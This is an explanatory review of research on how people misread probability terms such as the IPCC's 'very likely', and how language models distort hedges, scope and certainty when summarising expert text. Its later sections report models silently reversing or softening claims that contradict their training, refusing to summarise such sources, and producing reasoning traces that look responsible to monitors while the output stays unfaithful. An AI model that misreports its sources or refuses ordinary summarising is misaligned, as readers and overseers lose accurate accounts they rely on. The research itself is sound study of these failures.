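In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por gave 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability it was meant to convey. One group had no guidance, and another could open the IPCC's table of terms at any time. A third group saw the official probability range printed beside each term, and a fourth saw a narrower range within the official one.

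| Term | Official range | Median estimate, no range in the sentence | Median estimate, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without a printed range, the typical estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were at the very edge of the official ranges. The estimates for "very likely" and "very unlikely" fell outside their ranges, closer to 50%. The typical volunteer put "very unlikely" at 33%, the same as "unlikely". One of the sentences called a large, abrupt change in the Atlantic overturning circulation this century "very unlikely", so a reader could think the chance was one in three when the IPCC had put it below one in ten.

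Budescu and colleagues worry that such readings will lead the public to underestimate climate change. That concern applies to the "very likely" findings, but the same tendency leads readers to overestimate the risk of rare disasters.

Some of the errors may come from awkward wording. The team altered four IPCC statements to get enough sentences with "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and three of them became double negatives. A reader who missed the first negative in one of these would think that heat waves would very probably "not continue to become more frequent". But the sentence about the Atlantic has no double negative, and the team found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

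Readers also disagreed with each other. A quarter took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Access to the IPCC's table helped only a little. Across the four terms, 13.5% of the ranges given by volunteers with the table fell entirely within the official limits, compared with 6% for volunteers without it.

The problem also appears outside Illinois and in languages other than English. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a 2014 multinational study with almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people placed the probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC authors had intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the study covered 24 countries, and the vast majority of participants took "very likely" to mean around 70%. For users of a Summary for Policymakers, that is probably the most consequential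 misreading, because terms for low certainty seldom appear there.

The evidence on politics is mixed. In 2009 the team found no consistent link between readers' environmental attitudes and their estimates. In a larger American survey, published in 2012, readers' interpretations varied with their ideology and their beliefs about climate change.

### Printing the range beside the word

One remedy is to print the numerical range beside the term every time, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". In the Illinois experiment, this cut the share of best estimates outside the official ranges from 53% to 41%. In the multinational study, both groups had the IPCC's table, but only one also saw the ranges in the sentences. Printing the ranges there roughly doubled the share of estimates that fell within them for the strongest terms, from 19% to 37% for "very likely" and from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely".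 The share rose less for the milder terms, from 38% to 48% for "likely" and from 37% to 43% for "unlikely".

These tests make it easy for printed numeric ranges to look helpful, because a person who has just read "greater than 90%" can copy the number when asked for a percentage without understanding the sentence any better. Surprisingly, most participants in the multinational study still gave an answer outside the printed range.

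*Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) tested how 1,202 participants in Canada and the United States interpreted an invented intelligence forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. The forecast used NATO's scale, on which "likely" means 60% to 90% and "unlikely" means 10% to 40%. Among participants who had seen the full scale, 40% gave an estimate in the right range when the forecast contained only the word. The figure was 69% when the forecast gave the numerical range, with or without the word, so the improvement evidently came from the range. Carelessness may explain some of the wrong estimates, since about 19% of participants gave a best estimate outside the limits they had set themselves.

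Mandel and Irwin also suggest that estimates may drift towards 50% because many people who see only a word answer "50%" to mean "I don't know". Of the people who saw only a word, 37% answered between 49% and 51%, compared with 9% of those who saw the word and range and 6% of those who saw the range alone. Once the researchers excluded these answers, the typical estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" both fell within NATO's ranges, although they were still less extreme than those of people who had seen only numbers. The forecast was that half of the civilians would survive or die, which may also have put 50% into some people's heads. If "50%" did mean "I don't know", some readers had no probability in mind rather than a wrong one, and an average hides the difference.

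A likelihood term conveys a probability, but it can also suggest whether scientists agree. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, compared negative wording, such as "unlikely", with positive wording in eight experiments with 4,150 participants. In one, 481 British residents gave "unlikely" and "there is a small possibility" similar average probabilities, 24% and 19%. Yet 48% thought that a scientist who called a temperature rise "unlikely" was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 22% for "a small possibility". Swapping one phrase for the other would barely change the probability readers infer but could make the science seem more settled or more disputed. In another experiment, "10–33% probability" also suggested more agreement among scientists than "unlikely" did.

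Budescu's second recommendation is to redefine the terms to match how people already use them. Ranges derived from American readers' everyday usage matched about 40% of the estimates that Australian and British participants gave for the IPCC's sentences, compared with 26% for the official ranges. Some of that gain comes from making ranges wider. The IPCC's range for "very likely" is only ten percentage points wide, and a wider range would be easier to match but would tell readers less. The IPCC adopted neither change consistently in its Sixth Assessment Report (AR6), and the report's summary of the physical science still defines its likelihood terms in a footnote.

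### How IPCC authors read the same terms

Experts misread the scale too, though less often. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers working on AR6 and its special reports. Respondents gave a lower and an upper limit for "likely" and "very unlikely", with each term paired with either high or medium confidence. The table shows how often a respondent's whole range fell within the official one.

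| Term | Illinois volunteers with the IPCC table | IPCC authors, "high confidence" | IPCC authors, "medium confidence" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 16% | 50% | 18% |
| Very unlikely | 8% | 42% | 20% |

The high-confidence results are the fairer comparison, because a likelihood term without a confidence rating normally implies high confidence. In those results, authors stayed within the official ranges three to six times as often as the volunteers. The comparison is rough because the volunteers' scores are averages over three sentences per term and the two surveys used different sentences. Many of the 346 authors who opened the survey skipped questions, and those who answered may have cared more than most about uncertainty language.

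Even so, at least half of the authors' probability ranges conflicted with the IPCC's own definitions. An author who believes that "likely" starts at 55% may use it for a finding that doesn't qualify, which would make the chapter wrong before anyone summarises it. Among physical scientists, 87% said they were familiar or very familiar with the IPCC's guidance, compared with 64% of social scientists.

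The low scores for "medium confidence" are harder to interpret. Authors moved both of their limits towards 50% when a term came with that rating. The researchers counted this as a departure from the guidance, but it may be sensible. If the evidence that an event has less than a 10% chance is only moderate, a reader has reason to allow for a higher chance.

Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, raises a deeper difficulty for all of these scores, which is that the IPCC calculates its likelihoods in different ways. In its Fifth Assessment Report, the IPCC judged that greenhouse gases had "likely" caused between 0.5 and 1.3 °C of warming since 1951. That range came from classical confidence intervals, which describe how often a method would capture the true value over many repetitions. The report's estimate of how much the climate would warm if carbon dioxide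 doubled came from Bayesian statistics, which combine the data with prior assumptions to give the probability that the value lies in a range. Sometimes the IPCC merges both kinds of result into one estimate.

Dethier concludes that "likely" describes only how well a hypothesis scores against the evidence under the researchers' method. If so, the official range does not determine how strongly a reader should believe the finding, and a cautious reader who takes "very likely" to mean 86% may not be wrong. Taking "very unlikely" to mean 33% is much harder to defend in this way.

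### Generic sentences

Many findings reach readers without a hedge or a number. For example, "Statins reduce cardiovascular events" is a generic, a sentence about a whole category without a word such as "some" or "most". Readers can't tell from it which patients benefit or how many.

*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) compared how 192 laypeople, 240 people with postgraduate degrees and two language models interpret conclusions written as generics, in the past tense or with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests"). Each participant rated 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine, six in each form, and the researchers varied which conclusion appeared in which form. The ratings included scope, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people", and credibility. The researchers also collected 50 sets of answers from each model,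 ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The table gives the differences from laypeople's ratings of the generics.

| Group | Scope | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

A psychologist who writes a generic statement for the public may therefore expect people to read it more narrowly than they will. Training in the field seems to matter more than general education, since experts from other disciplines did not differ reliably from laypeople, though those groups were small. The models are a poor guide to how a scientist would read such a statement, because they interpreted generics even more broadly than laypeople did.

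The word "erred" assumes that the scientists were right, which the experiment doesn't establish because it didn't measure how widely each of the 18 findings really applies. Peters and colleagues also acknowledge that their question doesn't clearly distinguish how broad a claim sounds from how broad the reader believes the effect to be. For example, a cardiologist might answer from knowledge of statins, while a layperson can rely only on the sentence.

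Across all groups, readers thought "statins reduced" applied to fewer people than "statins reduce", by about a third of a point, and found it slightly more credible. But the change of tense affected psychologists much more than laypeople. Clelland and Haigh (2025), in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*, found no difference between generic and past-tense headlines, although readers took headlines with "some" to be a little narrower. A writer who wants lay readers to notice a limit should probably state it outright rather than rely on the past tense.

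Peters and colleagues also asked which wording would best report a statistically significant result of medium size. Of the human participants, 64% chose "this study suggests", while only 6% chose the bare generic, which many called overconfident. "Might" was also unpopular, and one participant remarked that a researcher "doesn't need any study at all to say that". DeepSeek's answers mostly matched the participants', but ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, and its explanations described it as direct and easy for non-experts to use.

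### Whether simpler text helps

ChatGPT-5's argument is worth considering, because a reader who can't follow the source text learns nothing from its caveats. The largest trial of simplification supports it. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini simplify 31 excerpts on subjects from law to medicine. They randomly assigned 4,563 people to read the originals, the simplified versions or both, and excluded anyone who had studied the subject. Each excerpt came with two multiple-choice questions.

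Readers of the simplified texts answered 48.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 44.3% for readers of the originals. For biomedical papers, the gain was 14.6 percentage points. The overall gain was about the same when people had to answer from memory. Readers of the simplified texts also rated the task about a third of a point easier on a five-point scale.

The researchers wrote the questions from the original texts without seeing the simplified ones, so the trial tested whether readers understood the original claims. If Gemini had dropped the answer to a question, scores should have fallen. But two questions can't cover every caveat in a text, and the system's design allowed some losses. The team chose the system's instructions using a readability score from 1 to 10 minus a penalty for errors, a formula in which one extra point of readability made up for five lost nuances.

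Confidence also rose, by about a quarter of a point. It rose significantly even in biology and in literature and philosophy, which the researchers don't list among the subjects with notable gains in correct answers. More than half of all answers were still wrong. Feeling surer without being right more often is dangerous for someone who has to approve a piece of work, because it removes a reason to ask for help. In Cochrane's pilot, consumers similarly preferred the professionals' summaries but learned less from them.

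Agrawal and Carpuat (2023) tested the rewrites themselves more strictly in *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?*. People read one of 60 newspaper passages in its original form, as simplified by a human editor, or as simplified by one of nine automatic systems. They then answered questions about the original's key facts, and could instead say that the passage didn't support any answer. Even with the best of the systems trained on examples of simplification, readers chose that option for at least 14% of the questions. All nine systems date from 2023 or earlier, and the best-known ran on GPT-3.5, so current models would probably lose less.

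Still, this test can miss the losses that matter most to a reviewer. In one example from Agrawal and Carpuat, a roboticist warns that an "off-the-shelf" drone will crash if it loses radio contact. The simplified version applies the warning to any drone. The original also describes a programme that "proposes using" drones to inspect bridges, which the simplified version changes to "will use". The first change widens the scope and the second raises the certainty, but the correct answers to the sample questions stay the same. The questions came from teaching material that editors had already simplified, and they cover only content that appears at every level of difficulty.

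Earlier trials mostly tested whether readers understood the rewrite. Agrawal and Carpuat point out that these studies assumed the human editors' simplifications were correct. In one study, from 1993, 483 Japanese students of English did better with either simplified or elaborated texts, which suggests that a rewriter can help people by adding explanation instead of cutting detail. Time savings are weaker evidence, because in a 2021 study people finished sooner when an automatic system had shortened the passage, whether or not the result was any simpler.

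### Losses in the writing and in the reading

A finding can lose meaning when someone rewrites it and again when someone reads the rewrite. Researchers can detect the first loss by comparing the documents and the second by asking people what "very likely" means, but neither method detects both. To measure both together, they would need to question people who had read only the rewrite about the hedges and limits in the source text. People who review an AI agent's account of its work would need to be tested the same way.

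The two losses can add up or cancel out. Suppose an engineer gives a flood wall an 85% chance of surviving tomorrow's storm, and the mayor will evacuate the streets behind it if the chance is below 80%. "Likely" is the strongest term that fits on the IPCC's scale. If the mayor reads it as the typical Illinois volunteer did, they will take the chance to be 67% and order an evacuation, even though the engineer's estimate was above the threshold and "likely" was a correct description of it.

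If the press officer weakens the term to "about as likely as not", more of the meaning is lost, and the mayor thinks the odds are roughly even. If the press officer writes "very likely" instead, that overstates the engineer's finding, but the mayor takes it to mean 86%, which is almost exactly what the engineer believes, and everyone stays at home.

But a press officer could not count on this. A deputy who knows the official scale would read the same words as at least 90%, while a quarter of the volunteers would have read them as below 70% and ordered the evacuation anyway. Writing "85%" would have given the mayor and the deputy the same starting figure.

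## Experiments on language models that rewrite expert text

Researchers can have many language models rewrite the same source text under different instructions, then compare each result with the original. In the comparisons of IPCC and medical documents, researchers did not control who wrote each summary or what the writer had been told to do.

### Broader claims in summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the abstracts and articles behind them. They coded a text as having a broad conclusion if its results included any of the following:

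- a generic claim about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- a finding in the present tense, where the past tense would tie it to the people studied
- a recommendation, such as advice to offer a therapy to patients

A summary counted as overgeneralised if it drew a broad conclusion and its source did not. A third researcher coded 100 of the texts without knowing which came from models, and mostly agreed with the two main coders.

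One of the trials tested dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The abstract reported that either of two weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. Its version omitted the doses, the 26-week period and the placebo comparison, and added a general claim that the drug is safe.

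Peters and Chin-Yee asked language models to summarize 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which had a broad conclusion. Given a simple request for a summary, Llama 3.3 produced 89 summaries with a broad conclusion, ChatGPT-4o 65 and DeepSeek 46. Across three versions of the request, broad conclusions were 26 to 73 percentage points more common in these three models' summaries than in the originals. The Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals, but 40 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries had a broad conclusion, so the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the summaries were faithful.

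Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models with people, using 100 clinical articles that had been summarised in NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. They had GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarise the same articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the human ones. This is a ratio of odds rather than percentages, so if half of the human summaries had contained a broad conclusion, for example, 83% of the models' would have.

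The choice of human summaries favours the humans, because Journal Watch writers are specialists writing for other specialists. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that press officers, who have reasons to exaggerate, might have done worse. In the British study of press releases, at least a third of the relevant releases exaggerated. The comparison also left out the Claude models, which had stayed closest to the abstracts. It therefore shows that three models generalised more than careful experts did, but not how models compare with human rewriters in general.

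The coding has a weakness too, because it treats a change from past to present tense as a broader claim. In the reader experiments, laypeople hardly distinguished "statins reduced" from "statins reduce". The coding therefore groups changes that would mislead few people with changes that remove limits a doctor would need, like the one about dulaglutide.

All ten models are now out of date. Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newest in March 2025. They found that most newer models generalised more than older ones, but the Claude models showed no such trend and ChatGPT-4.5 did better than ChatGPT-4o. The results are a poor basis for predicting how a model from late 2026 would behave.

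### A measure of changed certainty

A summary can keep the scope of a finding and still make it sound more certain. To detect this, Belem and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini compare each source text with its rewrite, labelled only "Text A" and "Text B", and rate on a five-point scale which expressed the main finding with greater certainty. The model rated each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time, and the pair counted as a tie if the two ratings favoured different texts. The team's measure, certainty distortion, is the share of pairs in which the model found a difference, however slight.

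The team compared the judge with 129 people, who together rated 240 pairs. The people often disagreed, with agreement of only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the average human rating, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual. The judge is therefore at least as good a guide to the consensus as one person, though the disagreement among raters makes that consensus weak.

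Random errors by the judge, like those in human annotators' labels, would probably inflate the total number of changes but would not create a lopsided pattern. A systematic bias toward certain phrasings could create one. As a partial check, Belem and colleagues scored the GPT models with an older classifier and got the same ranking.

The measured rate of changed certainty depends heavily on the method. Human annotators reported changed certainty in 60% of the pairs of findings they labelled from papers, news and tweets. Belem and colleagues' judge found a change in 23.9% of the human-written news sentences they tested from the same collection. Differences between tasks or models scored by the same judge are more trustworthy than any single percentage.

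### Where certainty changes most

The main test used 397 findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from radiology reports, half of them chosen because they contained a hedge or a similar expression. Five models paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote the scientific findings as if for *The New York Times* and the radiology sentences in simple language for a patient. The table shows the share of rewrites in which the level of certainty changed.

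| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, for patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

Rewriting in a news style distorted the findings most. Claude and Gemini tended to write that scientists "discovered" something, while GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept phrases like "our results show". According to the team's checks, the shorter length of the rewrites does not fully explain the changes.

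In the radiology columns, four of the five models changed a sentence's certainty less often when simplifying it for a patient than when simply paraphrasing it. Belem and colleagues don't explain this unexpected result. Perhaps a model told to simplify changes other things, such as the medical vocabulary, instead of the hedge. The simplified sentences might still have lost details that this measure doesn't capture.

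Most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. For scientific findings, Claude, Gemini and Qwen raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, while GPT-5.4 nano and Llama were roughly balanced. For radiology, four models raised it 1.5 to 3 times as often, and Llama lowered it more often. Claude and Gemini also strengthened about 20% of the scientific findings that were already confident, so the pattern can't be explained by tentative sentences having more room to become surer.

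Larger models did not reliably do better. In news style, the rate fell from 74.8% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% with Claude Opus 4.7, but the full GPT-5.4 had a rate of 46.1%, slightly higher than the nano version. A single figure for a model can also mislead, because the direction of the changes can depend on the task. GPT-5.4 lowered certainty in 31% of the news rewrites and raised it in 15%, but in paraphrases of radiology sentences it raised certainty in 16% and lowered it in only 3%. A correction that made all of its output more cautious would have made the news rewrites worse.

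Certainty changed less often when the models rewrote whole documents. When the same five small models rewrote abstracts, certainty changed in 15% to 25% of the claims that the judge could match, and increases outnumbered decreases by a ratio of between 3 to 1 and 11 to 1. In radiology reports, certainty changed in only 2% to 5% of matched claims. The team has not validated this version of the judge against human judgments, and these rates exclude claims that a summary omitted, since they have no match to compare.

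In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) paid more attention to dropped claims. They collected 1,200 hospital documents and used lists of cue words to find 9,184 expressions of diagnostic certainty, each attached to a condition, as in "possible pneumonia". Of these, 3,233 state that something is absent ("denies", "no evidence of") and so are not hedges. Three models then summarised the documents for the clinician taking over a patient's care and rewrote them in plain language for the patient.

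The clinician summaries mentioned about half of the conditions. Among those, the models kept the original level of certainty for 43% to 46%, and removed the expression of uncertainty and stated the condition outright for 38% to 42%. The patient versions were worse, mentioning 33% to 48% of the conditions and keeping the level of certainty for 34% to 39% of those. The models rarely made a condition sound more doubtful in either version.

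These losses are much larger than those Belem and colleagues found in radiology. The models in Du's experiment had to condense or rework documents averaging 572 words, whereas Belem's rewrote one sentence at a time, except in a document test that counted only matched sentences. Du and colleagues also detected losses differently, by searching the output for the condition's name or a recognised equivalent, so a patient version that said "lung infection" for "pneumonia" could count as an omission. Two reviewers with medical backgrounds checked 891 of the original pairs and judged 82% correct.

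The two studies also seem to disagree about patients because they make different comparisons. Belem's patient versions did better than paraphrases of the same sentences, while Du's did worse than summaries for clinicians. To find out whether plain language is safe, a hospital should compare the patient version with the document it would otherwise give patients.

Du and colleagues also tested whether a model could recognise the cues it was losing. Given short passages with one condition each, Gemini 2.5 Flash classified 78% of 500 expressions correctly, though it often confused "probable" with "possible". It had kept the right level for less than half of the conditions in its own summaries, so an inability to read hedges can't fully explain the losses.

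Scientists' own writing may be changing in the same way. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) found 23% less hedging in machine-learning papers after the release of ChatGPT, though a before-and-after comparison cannot show what caused the change.

### Turning probabilities into words

A rewriter who replaces figures such as "85%" with words needs to use those words consistently. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated predictions on topics from cancer to restaurant choices. Each prediction consisted of 100 sampled probabilities, and the model had to describe it with one of seven IPCC terms, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The researchers checked whether a model used stronger words for higher probabilities, and penalised models that used only a few of the terms. They did not score the models against the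 IPCC's probability ranges for the terms.

The models mostly gave the same answer when asked the same question again, but their wording did not track the numbers well. They did worse when describing how uncertain a prediction was. Supplying the exact summary figures did not solve the problem, so the models have difficulty choosing the words, not just with the statistics. Most of the nine models were small, though GPT-5.4 was also tested.

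A consistent error is hard for a reviewer to notice because the model gives the same wrong word when asked again. Printing the number beside the word helped human readers of IPCC sentences, and it would also let a reviewer catch the model's mistake.

### Claims that contradict a model's training

A model may also change a claim because it conflicts with what the model learned. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 940 pairs of invented documents. The documents in each pair have the same wording and structure, and both present their central claim as the conclusion of a large study. The claim agrees with what models normally say in one document and conflicts with it in the other, for example by repeating health misinformation. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a clearly separate disclaimer.

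Every model was less faithful to the conflicting claims than to the agreeable ones. The gap ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points when the researchers asked directly for a summary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, reporting 99% of the agreeable claims faithfully but 66.7% of the conflicting ones.

The gap includes both refusals and silent reversals, which affect readers very differently. On conflicting claims related to safety, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to write a summary 46.6% of the time and silently reversed the claim 1.3% of the time. A 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an open model, silently reversed the claim 46.9% of the time. A reader who gets a refusal knows to read the source, while one who gets a reversed summary comes away believing that the source supports the opposite conclusion.

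Models often summarised less faithfully when asked to reason first. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully reported only 10.3% of the conflicting claims and often described the document as a parody or thought experiment. Its reasoning traces typically contained arguments that the source was misinformation. These would look responsible to a person monitoring the traces, even though the task was only to report what the source said.

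Zahraei and colleagues trace much of the effect to preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In the large Tulu model, the gap grew from 4.2 to 31.2 points during this stage. They suggest that such training penalises faithful summaries of harmful claims, and that the model then becomes less faithful to other claims too. But safety training explains only part of the gap. When they retrained a smaller model without safety data, the overall gap shrank only from 21.8 to 20.2 points. Faithfulness improved by 7.5 points on safety claims but fell slightly on factual and mathematical ones.

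The invented documents probably exaggerate how often models reverse a source. The team also tested seven models on 328 real posts containing health misinformation. When asked directly, the models misreported 37% to 46% of the posts, but mostly by softening the claim, for instance by writing that the author "alleges" it. Only two of 4,592 responses reversed a post's meaning without saying so.

Some of the most valuable expert findings contradict accepted knowledge and are right. The conflicting claims in Zahraei's experiment were mostly false, so it doesn't show what models do with a true but surprising result. Belem and colleagues looked for a related effect in ordinary scientific findings and found almost no correlation between a model's agreement with a claim and the change in the claim's certainty. The override may therefore occur only when there is a flat contradiction, which few routine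 findings contain.

### What repetition does

Findings often go through more than one rewrite. For example, an agent's notes become a report, which another model condenses for a manager. Belem and colleagues simulated such a chain by having each model paraphrase its own output five times, and they compared each paraphrase with the original sentence.

With scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first paraphrase, and the rates then levelled off. With radiology sentences, the share that had become more certain kept rising. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it rose from 20% after one paraphrase to 40% after five. It would have reached 67% if each paraphrase had independently carried the same 20% risk and no lost hedge had been restored, so some sentences are evidently less likely to change than others.

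In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) ran longer chains, in which small models translated short English passages into another language and back, up to 100 times. One passage, translated through Thai, originally described a lorry driver who was fined after stone slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a passing car. By the tenth round it described a bus being fined, and by the hundredth, a small car receiving compensation after a collision and an explosion.

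Translating through French damaged the text far less than translating through Thai, probably in part because the models were trained on more French. Chains that mixed several languages and models quickly lost most of their facts, and after ten rounds only 5% to 8% of the statements in the text still agreed with the original. The models had seven to nine billion parameters and were already modest when the study appeared, so the speed of this loss is weak evidence about current systems.

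*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tests stronger models on long editing jobs. Its test, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of professional document, from accounting ledgers to crystallography files. Each task is paired with its reverse. For example, a model might split a ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge those files in a new session into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would recover the original. After ten such round trips, or 20 interactions, a program written for that type of document measures how much of the original content remains.

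| Model | After 2 interactions | After 20 interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 14.7% |

On average, the top three models corrupted about 25% of the content, and all 19 models corrupted about half. Python code was the only kind of document that most models could edit with almost no loss.

In individual runs, a model typically completed several round trips almost perfectly and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in one. These sudden failures account for about 80% of the total loss, although the averages suggest slow decay. A reviewer who spot-checks an early version might therefore see nothing wrong. Weaker models mainly deleted content, whereas the strongest mainly altered it. Alterations are harder to spot than deletions, because a ledger with a wrong figure can still look complete.

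Editing a ledger differs from summarising an expert's findings for a layperson, and the test deliberately includes hard reorganisations and irrelevant files. The test is still useful evidence about AI agents, which may revise the same document many times before anyone reads it.

Whether errors compound or level off seems to depend on three conditions. The simplest is how much content remains that rewriting could still remove. Belem's radiology sentences contained 4.84 expressions of uncertainty per 100 words, and the scientific findings contained 1.54. When a paraphrase removes one hedge from a radiology sentence, the next paraphrase often has another to remove, but a scientific sentence may have only one to lose. The team suggests this as a possible contributor but has not tested it.

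The loss of accuracy also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. With the temperature close to zero, Mohamed's passages lost some accuracy in the first two French round trips and then stayed stable, presumably because the model had reached wording that it translated the same way every time. At higher temperatures, each round could introduce a new variation, and accuracy kept falling.

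The third condition is whether each step involves a new task. The paraphrasing chains repeated one task, but DELEGATE-52 alternates between sorting, merging, converting and other edits, each of which can damage a different part of the document. Even so, the loss slows down. GPT-5.4 ended with a score of 71.5%, but would have ended with 56% if it had kept 94.3% of what remained on every round trip. In runs of 100 interactions, its score fell below 60% without levelling off.

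These chains are evidence about models, not people. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 language-model simulations of human society, reports that "telephone game" decay can disappear or reverse under stricter experimental rules, such as giving the simulated people different backgrounds and lasting memories. That finding undermines claims about how rumours spread among humans, but it does not affect a comparison between a ledger and the version a model returns.

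The newest models in these tests are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and each company has since released stronger ones. The stronger models probably do better on long editing jobs, since GPT-5.4 scored almost five times as high on DELEGATE-52 as GPT-4o, a model from 16 months earlier. There is less reason to expect similar progress in preserving the expert's degree of certainty, because large models did not consistently do better than small ones.

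### Remedies that helped

Telling a model exactly what to preserve usually helps. Du and colleagues repeated their experiment with an instruction to use only the source, add no diagnoses and keep uncertain statements uncertain. The table shows the share of mentioned conditions that kept their original level of certainty.

| Model | Clinician summary, basic request | With the instruction | Patient version, basic request | With the instruction |
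|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 63% | 34% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 63% | 39% | 46% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 44% | 56% | 38% | 48% |

With the instruction, the models also mentioned more of the conditions. With both effects combined, Gemini's clinician summaries conveyed 39% of all the conditions at the right level of certainty, up from 23% with the basic request. A summary has to leave some conditions out, so the goal was not 100%, but even with the instruction the models stated as definite about a quarter of the conditions they mentioned.

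Belem and colleagues added three instructions to their scientific tasks: keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and don't change the certainty. Together, these cut the share of news-style rewrites with changed certainty from 64.3% to 41.9%, and the share of paraphrases from 50.6% to 40.1%. Only the instruction about certainty removed most of the bias towards overstatement. The remaining errors were then split about equally between overstatement and understatement, so they could balance out on average while still misleading the reader of a single sentence.

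In DELEGATE-52, GPT-5.4 preserved more content when it had less text to handle. After 20 interactions, it kept 77.8% of the content without the irrelevant files and 71.5% with them. It kept 91.4% of the content in documents of about 1,000 tokens (chunks of text roughly the size of a short word), but 59.9% in documents ten times as long.

Training can change behaviour that instructions don't affect. Zahraei and colleagues rebuilt the pairs used in preference training so that the faithful summary of a conflicting claim was the preferred answer. Retraining on these pairs cut the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

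### Remedies that backfired

In one study, a general request for accuracy made summaries worse. Peters and Chin-Yee tested a prompt that included the words "do not introduce any inaccuracies", and another that told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step. Of the 100 original medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the summaries had one.

| Model | Simple request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
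|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Asking the models to be accurate raised the number for every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracies might make them more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant think of one. Nobody has tested that explanation. Another possible explanation is that the request didn't specify what kind of inaccuracy to avoid, and a model can change "reduced" to "reduces" without getting any fact wrong. But Belem's general instructions did reduce distortion, so vagueness alone doesn't explain the result.

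An instruction can also forbid useful behaviour. Zahraei and colleagues told models to report the source faithfully and add no knowledge, opinion or judgement. Faithfulness rose by a median of 8.8 points across 15 models but fell in five. Before the instruction, Gemma 3 12B had often reported a dubious claim accurately and then added a separate disclaimer, which was both faithful and honest. The instruction ruled out the disclaimer, and the model's faithfulness fell by 26.3 points on one group of claims about safety and social bias.

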